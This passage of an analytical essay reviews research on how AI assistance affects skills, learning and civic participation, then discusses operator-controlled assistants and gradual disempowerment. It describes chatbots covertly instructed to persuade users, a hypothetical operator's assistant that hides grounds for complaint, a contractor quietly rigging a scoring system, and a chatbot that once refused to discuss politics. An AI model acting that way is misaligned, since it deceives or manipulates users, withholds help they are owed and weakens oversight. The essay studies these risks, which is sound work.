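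Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the decline wears off once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

The Norwegian result does not rule out harm. For the experienced doctors, a fall of about five percentage points is within the range of statistical uncertainty. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also included no group of doctors who never used AI. The less experienced doctors might have been expected to improve over the roughly year and a half between the first and last phases, so their flat result could mean they missed a gain they would otherwise have made.

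Researchers have not yet established whether doctors who train with AI go on to perform well without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps these endoscopists detect more adenomas. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

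### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments on learning are easier to run than experiments on experts, and there are now many. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three with 1,222 American adults for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each, randomly chosen participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Two experiments used fraction problems and one used reading questions from practice papers for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

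| Test without AI | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that requirement by asking the AI for answers. In the second experiment they screened everyone with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

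The skipping shows that part of the gap comes from reduced effort. In each experiment, the AI group's extra skipping was about half as large as its shortfall in correct answers, though in the second experiment the difference in skipping could be due to chance. This is only a rough guide, because people who skipped a problem might have got it wrong anyway. People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, but the AI group had missed some practice and become less willing to struggle, neither of which is deskilling in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

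*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examined how AI assistance affects learning a new skill at work, rather than keeping an existing one. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software engineers a task using a programming library they hadn't used before, and a random half had an AI assistant. The AI group was faster by about two minutes out of 25, a difference that could be due to chance. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. According to Anthropic, the AI company where the study took place, the gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code.

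### Homework and exams

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the most cited experiment in schools, with about 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises the result: students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on practice problems than students who couldn't, but then did 17% worse on an exam they took without it.

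The exam followed in the same 90-minute session, so it can't show what years of such practice would do. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China over up to 30 months. Nobody assigned these students to use AI. They started at different times, and about 80% were using it by June 2025. The researchers compared the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never started.

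Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45. But their marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The effect on high school and college entrance exams built up more slowly. Scores were about 7% lower on average across all users, but among students who had used AI for two years or more, they were 24% lower for high school and 18% lower for college.

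These effects are enormous. A 20% fall in monthly exam scores amounts to 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the year group to the lowest tenth. The figure is this large partly because averaging seven to nine subjects narrows the spread between students. Measured against the spread in a single subject, the effect is about half as large. That would still be very large for anything that happens in schools, which is reason enough to want the result replicated elsewhere.

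One objection is that teenagers who lose interest in school may turn to AI for homework and would have done badly anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that before students started using AI, their marks were almost identical to those of students who never did. Only five students not using AI saw their marks fall by more than 20% within six months, even in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it. If sudden losses of interest were common, there should have been many more. This answers the objection well for the monthly exams, but less well for the entrance exams, which each student takes once or twice, and for the two-year figures, which depend on the small number who started early. Students also gave their starting dates from memory, although teachers told them to look up when they had registered.

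About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI, and still got good marks. These students account for most of the loss in exam scores. Those who used AI but spent as long on homework as before did nearly as well in exams as non-users. Losses were greatest in social subjects, especially politics and geography, and smallest in Chinese.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that, in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, students on a commercial learning platform spent less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot can answer. Fan reports that their later scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. A general decline in motivation would not easily explain both changes.

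### Help that leaves people the work

Bastani and colleagues gave another group of students the same model with instructions to offer hints and withhold solutions. These students did 127% better during practice than students without AI, and did not do detectably worse on the exam. Because the versions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the tool's design matters. Fan cautions that the result suggests, but does not establish, that hints can prevent the harm.

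An assistant can also let users choose whether to see a complete answer. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 British adults practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave guidance first and a complete answer only to people who asked for one. On a later test without help, people who had used the plain version of this assistant got 62% right, and people who had never had AI got 65%. The difference could easily be chance, but the study can't rule out a real loss. Fewer than 40% of those with the plain version ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they had mainly wanted answers.

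Some of Maier and colleagues' participants also received short comments on how they had been using the assistant and what that meant for their practice. One reason to try this is that the Turkish students hadn't noticed they were learning less. People who got the comments asked for fewer complete answers and did somewhat better on the test, though the improvement in scores was only just statistically significant. Offering more points for work done with less help neither reduced requests for complete answers nor raised test scores.

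In other experiments, AI left people more skilled. Fan reports that Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant and then tested everyone alone under supervision. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the advantage remained a week later. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who read mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those with no help. In a trial with 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, participants practised responding to others with empathy while an AI judged and coached them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation, according to Fan.

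Other results are flat or mixed. Trattner cites a study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people make a series of decisions and had no detectable effect, good or bad, on their performance after it was removed. Rani and colleagues ran a four-week study of news judgement, with no comparison group working without AI. Over the four weeks, people's accuracy before they got AI help in each session didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items straight after using AI fell.

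How people use the same assistant also seems to matter. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had adults solve puzzles from the board games Connect Four and Othello with an assistant that had access to the best next move. People who explained their reasoning to it tended to play better on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), while people who just asked for the move tended to play worse (−0.22).

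Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested how AI help affected 124 adults' ability to solve logic puzzles. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help revealed one piece of the solution and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point. When the help ended, all groups were equally accurate, but people who had lost only 0.1 of a point per request took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved the most. How often they asked made no difference once the researchers accounted for time spent working alone.

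These last findings are correlations, and stronger players may be more likely to think aloud. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence against that explanation, since people who later asked for answers had done about as well on the opening test as people who later asked for hints. But the test had only three easy questions, which can't reveal much about someone's character, and the people who asked for answers may have cared less. The hint-giving tutor and the comments on AI use are better evidence, because the researchers decided who got them.

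Research on calculators is another reason not to assume harm. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. Margondai and colleagues, who cite both reviews, suggest that generative AI might be different because a chatbot can work out which sum to do as well as do the arithmetic, while a calculator leaves the first step to the student.

### How long the effects last

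This research strongly suggests that people who let AI produce the answers do worse shortly afterwards on the same kind of task than people who practised alone. Randomised experiments have found this effect in school mathematics, reading and programming. The exceptions are mostly cases where people kept working on the task themselves, either because the tool made them or because they chose to.

The evidence on longer periods is thinner, and most of it concerns skills that people never gained. In an experiment by André Barcaui with 120 participants, those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. The Chinese students' losses lasted for years, but they kept using AI, so nobody knows how quickly they would catch up if they stopped. The estimated loss from five months' use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to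 about 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers adapted.

For adults who already have a skill, the evidence of lasting loss comes from the studies of pilots and accountants, who didn't use modern AI, and of Polish doctors, whose decline may have been temporary. The Norwegian trial is evidence against lasting loss. Some loss is reasonable to expect after a decade without practice, as with any skill, but no study of generative AI has run that long. Fan argues that none of this research supports a claim about whole populations in either direction, because the experiments are small and the companies with data on millions of users don't test what those users can do alone.

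### When the system is wrong

A person who supervises an AI system can have weak skills for years without anyone noticing, because the skills make little difference while the system is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that a city's older scoring system ranks 800 of 8,000 households wrongly each month, and its well-practised reviewers catch 70% of these errors and miss 240. A better system makes only 160 errors, but its reviewers have little to do and now catch just 20%, so they miss 128. If a fault then makes the better system as inaccurate as the old one for a month, and its reviewers still catch 20% of the errors, they will miss 640.

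| Situation | Errors made | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, practised reviewers | 800 | 70% | 240 |
| Better system, unpractised reviewers | 160 | 20% | 128 |
| Better system with a fault, unpractised reviewers | 800 | 20% | 640 |

In a normal month, households are better off with the new system even though its reviewers have lost most of their skill. On these numbers, households are also better off in the long run unless the system fails in more than about one month in five. Deskilling is therefore not always a reason to reject automation, and a city could knowingly accept it, as most people accept that they can't repair their own cars.

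Deliberate errors can be harder to catch than accidental ones. A faulty system's mistakes may look odd even to a tired reviewer, but a contractor that wants its cheapest tenants moved up the list would look for a change that reviewers won't recognise, and the same households would lose out every month. To catch this, reviewers would most need to be able to tell that a plausible result is wrong and work out why. The pilots had trouble with similar skills when their automation was off, and the engineers with an AI assistant were least likely to learn them.

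Checking a result can take less skill than producing it. An auditor can compare waiting times for disabled and non-disabled applicants without knowing how to rank them, and the city could have another supplier's AI score the same households. Both checks would help, but when the two systems disagree, whoever decides which one is right needs to know what a sound ranking looks like.

The research on learning suggests that officers could keep that knowledge by ranking a small random sample of households themselves each month, before seeing the system's answer, and then looking into any differences. The city would have to pay for staff time that the system was meant to save, but officers would get regular practice and the city would get an independent check on the contractor.

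## Civic skills, and whether AI help can stand in for them

Most people learn civic skills, such as writing to an official or chairing a meeting, while doing something else, often their jobs, and AI now does part of many of those jobs. Housing officers can keep up their judgement by ranking a few households themselves because the city pays for their time, but nobody pays citizens to practise civic skills.

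### Where people learn to act politically

The standard account of civic skills comes from the American political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady. They surveyed more than 15,000 Americans and then interviewed 2,517 of them at length, as they explained in The American Prospect. Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995), in *Beyond SES*, argue that people begin to learn these skills when young and develop them as adults in workplaces, associations, churches and synagogues. Nonpolitical activities can teach them too, as when a parent who organises a school book fair learns things that would also help in running a campaign.

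Kirlin (2003), in *The Role of Civic Skills in Fostering Civic Engagement*, lists the civic skills counted in the book *Voice and Equality*. These include vocabulary and command of English, writing letters, going to meetings, taking part in decisions, planning or chairing a meeting, and giving a presentation or speech. Civic skills predicted political participation better than job level, free time or membership of organisations did.

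People get by far the most practice in these skills at work, but that practice is also the most unequal, since people with higher family incomes get much more of it. Churches spread it more evenly. American blue-collar workers were more likely to practise civic skills in church than in a union, mainly because so few belonged to unions.

If AI writes letters, summarises meetings and prepares presentations at work, fewer people may learn civic skills there. That conclusion depends on several steps, and researchers have tested only some of them.

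| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People practise civic skills at work and in associations | A large American survey supports it |
| This practice makes them more active in politics | Single surveys support it, but a Swedish panel found no effect of practice at work |
| AI takes over enough of the practice to matter | Nobody has measured this |
| People who practise less become worse at these tasks | Experiments show it for fractions, reading and programming, but not for meetings or letters to officials |
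| Operators and officials then face weaker control | Untested |

The evidence for the second step is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, the Swedish panel study that counted against Pateman, also found no support for Verba and colleagues' claim about skills. British panel data from 1991 to 2008 suggest that being active in associations does raise political participation, though by less than earlier studies had found. On work, however, *Empowered for democracy* (2026) proposes that employees who supervise others feel more capable and become more involved in politics as a result. Whether supervising AI agents would have the same effect is an open question, since agents don't need persuading and can't vote a supervisor out.

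The third step depends on which tasks AI takes over. It can draft a letter or a speech, but the employee may still have to deliver the speech and answer questions about it. The losses would also be uneven. A well-paid manager could lose a lot of practice at writing letters and giving presentations, while a cleaner whose job never involved them would lose none. Automation could therefore narrow the gap in civic skills by weakening the manager's skills, without making the cleaner any better able to oppose an operator.

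A new survey using the old questions might miss the change, because Verba and colleagues asked whether people did these things, not how well they did them alone. An employee who sends twenty chatbot-written letters a week would still count as someone who writes letters.

AI could also give people more practice in civic skills. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI characters based on real people's recorded views to teach users how to find consensus. The tool is based on the idea that people learn democratic skills through experience and feedback, and that everyday life offers too little of either.

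### Judging the news alone

The most direct evidence on a civic skill concerns telling real news from fake. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had 67 people judge headlines paired with pictures in three sessions over a month. Half the items were real and half AI-generated. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot instructed to argue for the right answer, and then judged them again. Afterward, they judged new items without the chatbot.

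Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But on the new items that followed, people did 15 points worse in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this drop came from people mistaking more fake items for real news. They recognised real news about as well as before.

If people had lost the skill, they should also have done worse at the start of later sessions. Their accuracy at the start of the last session was 7 points lower than at the start of the first, but this difference could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues think short-term dependence or tiredness may explain part of the larger drop. Boredom with the study could also have contributed. Nobody can separate these causes because the study had no group that judged news for a month without AI. Also, of the 105 people who began the study, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

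The chatbot in this study was more reliable than any a citizen is likely to use. Before the study began, the researchers removed the six items out of 55 that it had classified wrongly, so agreeing with it was always right. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed their minds in 81% of conversations. The study can't show how many participants would have adopted a wrong answer from the chatbot.

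Eighteen of the 67 participants began the month sceptical of the chatbot and ended it saying it had taught them something, although the group as a whole became no better at judging news without its help. The Turkish students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 had misjudged their own learning in much the same way. The style of help may also matter here, since participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to spot more fakes afterwards, but this was an exploratory correlation in a small sample.

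### Learning facts from chatbots

Chatbots look better when researchers measure political knowledge. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) estimate that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice before the 2024 general election. The researchers, most of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, then ran an experiment with 1,147 people. Each person researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19) using either a chatbot or a search engine.

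Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost exactly the same amount. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the others about 20. In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told the chatbot to flatter users or to persuade them of a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction detectably changed how well people distinguished true statements from false ones.

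Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports similar results from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help and about as much as people who used Google.

The British researchers tested people right after they had finished their research, so the results can't show what people would remember or could work out later. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher followed Californian voters for longer. In October 2024 they gave about half of 1,463 people a chatbot that answered questions using the state's official voter guide, and gave the rest the guide itself. The chatbot users did 18% better on questions that required reading further into the guide, and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

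A week later, everyone took a similar quiz without the chatbot or the guide. The chatbot group no longer had an advantage, but it did as well as the guide group, which is mildly reassuring about dependence, at least after a week. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said they voted.

The result on confidence differs from what many people fear. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), the researcher Rafael Batista warns that a chatbot may reinforce a voter's existing leaning, making the voter more confident without teaching them more. The result and the warning could both be right, because BallotBot answered from one official document, while an ordinary chatbot draws on sources that its operator chooses and doesn't fully disclose.

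It is less clear who benefits. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations in which a chatbot tutored people on political issues without giving them final answers. Fuller explanations were linked to greater knowledge only through the user's own mental effort, which the researchers inferred from wording that suggests reasoning or doubt. Longer conversations mainly helped reflective people who already felt able to understand politics. If that pattern is general, AI tutoring could widen the gap between confident citizens and the rest. BallotBot provides some evidence against this. It made information seem easier to get for people who knew little about the measures, but only if they also learned how well they had done on the first questions.

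### What people hand over

Experiments assign people a political task, but most people use chatbots for other reasons. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used AI classifiers to sort 4.30 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that included asking how a government benefit works.

The conversations came from three public collections with different kinds of users, so the figure is not an estimate for all users. The share was 3.3% in the largest collection and 18.7% in one made up of conversations people had chosen to share. Zu also found that the classifier tended to label too much as political compared with human coders.

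People mostly wanted practical help:

| Purpose of political messages | Share |
|---|---|
| Finding information or an explanation | 64.7% |
| Writing or editing text | 13.0% |
| Summarising, translating or extracting from documents | 11.8% |
| Expressing or arguing an opinion | 9.4% |
| Mobilising people, party work, and direct help with agencies or the law | Just over 1% in total |

In the largest collection, about 19% of political conversations with chatbots were about government services, and 5% were about elections and voting.

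Only part of this overlaps with Verba and colleagues' list. People use chatbots to read and write but seldom to bring other people together, so of the four steps of democratic control, AI helps with noticing, judging and the paperwork for a sanction, but rarely with organising. Zu's data also don't show what users would have done without the chatbot. Those who would have written the letter alone missed some practice, while those who would have given up lost nothing and have now sent a letter.

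### Cheaper dealings with the state

The best argument for AI help is that it could keep people from giving up when they deal with a public agency. They need time, a grasp of the rules and some confidence, and Zu cites research showing that these demands stop eligible people from claiming benefits or contesting decisions. Zu argues that chatbots reduce the demands by explaining, translating and drafting, though the study doesn't measure whether more people obtain what they are owed.

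The people with the most to gain from AI help are those officials seldom hear from. In Verba and colleagues' survey, people in the bottom fifth by income were half as likely to contact an official as those in the top tenth. When disadvantaged people contacted officials about basic needs such as housing or health, 71% were raising a problem that directly affected them or their families. One example from the survey was a complaint about conditions in a housing project.

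Reducing the time an appeal takes could change whether someone files it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an appeal against a housing ranking takes a tenant six hours, she values her time at $25 an hour, and she has a one-in-five chance of winning something worth $600 to her. She would spend $150 worth of time for an expected gain of $120, so she doesn't appeal. If a chatbot cuts the work to one hour, the appeal takes only $25 worth of her time and becomes worthwhile.

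The gain may shrink if everyone does the same. If thousands of new appeals arrive and the overworked office upholds only one in twenty, her expected gain falls to $30, barely more than her hour is worth. Officials may also take a well-written letter less seriously once it no longer shows that the sender cared enough to spend an evening on it. The city could respond by hiring staff, having its own AI read the appeals, or making appeals harder, but only hiring staff clearly helps the tenant.

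AI help also has to be accurate if it is to stand in for civic skills. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that researches democracy. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when or where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. When asked about voting in a Michigan congressional district, Anthropic's Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

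Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The testers said they had compared that interface with the regular one and found similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

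These failures don't contradict the British experiment. Luettgau and colleagues asked about national issues that thousands of sources discuss, whereas a local registration deadline may appear on a few official pages and change from one election to the next. A mistake about the deadline can also do more harm, because it can prevent someone from voting at all, while a voter who believes one false claim about crime can still vote sensibly.

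NPR's reporters also asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list that matched their politics, every chatbot except Google's Gemini supplied one. Some campaigns now write material specifically so that chatbots will find and repeat it.

### A citizen with a perfect agent

Better systems would make fewer of these mistakes, but how much of the worry would remain if they made none? Dana, who is on the housing list, could have an AI agent with accurate information about her circumstances and values. It would read every council paper, file every complaint she has grounds for, and recommend the votes she would choose herself with unlimited time to study. If she followed all its advice and read nothing, would she have control over the people who run the list?

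On the elections-based account, Dana has as much democratic control as any voter can. Riker asked only that voters know when they are unhappy and recognise the names on the ballot, and Dana far exceeds that. If most voters in the city had agents like hers, they would be more likely to trace a favour to the mayor and to punish it, so the mayor would have to turn down larger offers.

Mill would see Dana as a mentally passive person under a wise guardian, but unlike his despot, her guardian works for her and she can dismiss it. People who hire a good lawyer keep control of their case even if they couldn't have written the pleadings themselves. A tenants' union delegates in the same way when it pays someone to read the city's records, and this makes its members stronger.

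Mill's concern applies more strongly to Dana's values. People often work out what they want from politics by arguing with others and seeing how their choices burden them. A tenant on a housing board may arrive at a meeting wanting a shorter wait for her own family and leave thinking that disabled applicants should go first. An agent that serves the values Dana had when she switched it on would never send her to a meeting like that. If it instead predicts how the meeting would have changed her mind, it has started to decide her values for her.

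The agent may also leave Dana without allies. Verba and colleagues found that people take part in politics when they have the motivation, the skills and resources, and contact with people who are already active, who usually invite them to join. An agent can replace many of the skills, but Dana may never meet the neighbour who would have asked her to join a delegation. When forty tenants attend a meeting together, the council also learns that they can regroup before the election, which it would not learn from forty separate filings.

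On balance, Dana does have control as long as the agent stays perfect, though she has control over results more than a share in deciding what they should be. That would be a large improvement for someone who now has neither. But she cannot tell whether the agent is perfect. If it overlooked one in every twenty grounds for complaint, her experience of using it would be almost the same.

### When the operator supplies the agent

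Suppose the contractor that ranks the households also gives every applicant a free AI assistant. The assistant could give excellent, truthful help with benefits, schools and local elections but never suggest that an applicant question the ranking.

If the assistant's silence cut the chance of exposure from 80% to 20%, the largest offer that elections deter would fall from 24 to 6, using the invented figures given earlier for the price of an official. Meanwhile, voters might get better at catching everyone else's favours, which would make the assistant look trustworthy.

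An assistant could also push people towards actions that suit its operator. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes research in which chatbots were told to persuade people to sign real British petitions, on subjects such as protecting trees, without revealing that aim. The chatbots could move people to act. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that talking with an AI shifted British adults' political opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a fixed message from the same model. The extra shift was only about three or four points on a 100-point scale, after conversations averaging nine minutes. Dana would use her assistant for years, and nobody knows whether such effects would add up or wear off.

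In Luettgau and colleagues' trials, by contrast, telling a chatbot to persuade people made no difference to how well they told true statements from false ones. Perhaps an operator could more easily change what people want or do than make them believe something false. The contractor's simplest method, leaving things out, differs from both.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gives people some protection against a chatbot trying to change their views. But a warning can only make Dana suspicious of what the assistant tells her. To learn what the assistant has left out, she needs another source, such as an agent from a company with no stake in the contract, a newspaper or a neighbour.

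### When the agent disappears

Dana's agent might go offline, become too expensive or stop answering political questions. A chatbot can already discuss politics on one occasion and refuse on another. NPR describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT in September 2026 and reminded it that it had once refused to talk about politics with him.

How well Dana would cope depends on what she could do before she had the agent. If she had spent twenty years writing to officials, she would probably be slow at first and then recover, as people generally do with a skill they once had. If she had used the agent since she was eighteen, she might never have learned which office handles a complaint or how to write a persuasive one. The BallotBot study is somewhat reassuring about short-term use, but its participants were adults who had grown up without chatbots, and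 they used the tool for only a week.

Timing could matter more than skill. An agent's failure does little harm in a quiet month, but three days before an appeal deadline or an election it may leave no time to relearn anything. The company that can switch the agent off therefore has some power over Dana even if it never does so, and she may hesitate to complain about that company. A tenants' union offers some protection, because its members can still meet and share out the work when the software is down.

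### When everyone has the same agent

If every household uses the same agent, there is no other agent to catch its mistakes. Suppose tenants use five different agents, and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing a rigged scoring rule, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000, compared with one in ten if everyone uses the same agent. Real agents learn from overlapping data and read many of the same websites, so five of them would protect the tenants less than this calculation implies.

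In the American voting test, accuracy varied so much between chatbots that a city where everyone relied on the worst one would have had far more misinformed voters than a city where everyone relied on the best. Voters who use different chatbots can at least notice when their answers about a deadline disagree, and look it up.

A shared agent that served every household could also notice that those with a disabled member wait longer, tell them so and, with their permission, put them in touch with one another. That would take care of the hardest part of noticing the problem and much of the work of organising. But it would also let the agent's operator decide which groups of citizens find out that they have something in common.

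Today's models may not tend to make such introductions. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) argues that by default they treat people as separate individuals with private problems, rather than as citizens with roles and responsibilities in shared institutions, and that companies' training methods don't aim to correct this. If that is right, forty families who asked the same agent for help would each get an excellent letter, but no suggestion that they act together. A tenant might get a better answer by asking whether anyone else has the same problem, but would have to know enough about politics to ask.

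## Being needed as a source of control

Several writers argue that the people on the housing list could still lose control of their government even if they all had an agent as good as Dana's, could run a meeting and voted in every election. Their reason is that officials respond to citizens partly because governments need people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. If machines did most of that, officials could ignore even very capable citizens with little risk to themselves.

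The worry is that most people could eventually lose their leverage, as the city's housing clerks did, and that voting might not protect them.

### Why rulers shared power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give poorer people the vote, even though those people would use it to tax them. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced electoral reform in 1831, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

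Elites could have offered money instead, but the poor had little reason to think the payments would outlast the unrest. An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the paper's model, shows why this matters. A poor household has an income of 10 a year. It would have 14 if the state redistributed as much as it could, and 12 after a revolution, which destroys some of the country's wealth. People can organise a revolution only about one year in ten, and the elite pays the extra 4 only in those years.

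In a year of unrest, the household can expect about 108 over the next ten years if it accepts the elite's money (14 now, then an average of 10.4 a year). Revolution would bring 120, so the household revolts if money is all it is offered. The vote would bring 140, because poor voters can insist on 14 every year. If unrest were possible in three years out of four, the elite's money would be worth 131, which is more than revolution would bring, so the elite could stay in charge by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, with Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before it got real democracy.

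Suppose that automated surveillance and armed drones then reduce the household's expected payoff from revolution to 9 a year, down from 12. The household now does better by accepting its original 10, so the elite needn't offer anything. In this model, automation changes the outcome only if it replaces soldiers and police, so a system that ranks housing applicants would have no effect.

AI that matches people at all kinds of decision-making may not always favour governments. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that it could make the state too strong for citizens to restrain, or give private groups so much power that the state can no longer govern. Ordinary people would have little control in either case.

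In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arise and last, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolution was the main reason voting spread, and gives more weight to the need for soldiers and workers. Rulers found it easier to raise large armies when they offered political rights in return, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industrialists also came to need educated workers, which made public schooling more attractive to people in power.

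Others think workers' power came from their ability to stop production. In Marxist Sociology's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019), the sociologist Adaner Usmani traces democracy to the capacity of the poor "to disrupt the routines of the rich". Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig provide some support for this in *Who Revolts?* (2019). They collected data on opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006 and found that those dominated by industrial workers were more likely than others to result in democracy. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

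### From history to AI

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, describes how business and voters came to want some of the same things in the twentieth century. Public spending on health and education gave voters a chance at a better job and gave companies the workers they needed. AI companies that hire only a small part of the population may see little reason to support that spending.

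*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that people keep governments and markets roughly in line with their wishes both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because governments and markets can't run without their work and judgement. A tax office needs people who earn money, and an army needs soldiers who will follow its orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may be more important, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

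On this view, nobody has to plan a takeover. Each company automates to keep up with its rivals, and each state automates to keep up with other states. The companies that gain can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. A government may try to help by paying people who have lost their jobs, but those people then depend on a government that no longer needs them.

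Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states invest in schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. They accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but ask who would fund the schools once the pupils' future work was worth nothing to the state.

The weakest point in the argument is the claim that votes lose their force when people's work is no longer needed. This seems too hasty, since voters can demand schools that bring the treasury no return, just as they demand care for people who will never work again. To judge the claim, it helps to know how much the need for their work protected people in the first place.

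### When need is not enough

Rulers and employers have often depended on people who had no political power. Between 1890 and 1908, states in the American South took the vote away from most Black men, though the region's farms relied on Black workers. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar today but can't vote there. The German Empire conscripted men but didn't let them choose its government.

In each of these cases, people whose work mattered couldn't refuse together without great danger, or employers could replace anyone who complained. People therefore have leverage only when someone needs what they provide and they can withhold it together. Civic skills help people refuse together, which is one reason ability and leverage are hard to separate in practice.

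Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. Automation would remove a source of control that was never reliable, though it may have been the best that many people had.

### What a strike costs

A hypothetical delivery company takes in $1 million a day and pays its staff $600,000, leaving a profit of $400,000. If the staff strike, the company saves their wages but takes in nothing unless AI can do some of the work.

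| What AI can do during a strike | Daily profit during the strike | Profit lost in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| None of the work | $0 | $4 million |
| Half the work, for $350,000 a day | $150,000 | $2.5 million |
| All the work, for $700,000 a day | $300,000 | $1 million |
| All the work, for $620,000 a day | $380,000 | $200,000 |

The last column is roughly the most that the company would give up to avoid a ten-day strike. In the bottom two rows, the strike threat has lost 75% or 95% of its value, but AI still costs more than the staff do, so the company has no reason to lay anyone off. Workers can therefore lose most of their leverage well before any job losses show up in employment figures.

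AI can also make a strike more powerful. Suppose AI costs the company $200,000 a day, raises its daily revenue to $1.6 million and is useless without the staff. The company now makes a profit of $800,000 a day after all its costs, and would lose $8 million in a ten-day strike. The strike's power depends on whether AI can work without the staff, rather than on how much AI the company uses.

Leverage could also be uneven. If AI did nearly all of a company's work but still relied on twenty technicians, those twenty could stop the whole company. They might use that power for everyone's benefit or accept very high pay instead.

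### Oil states as a test

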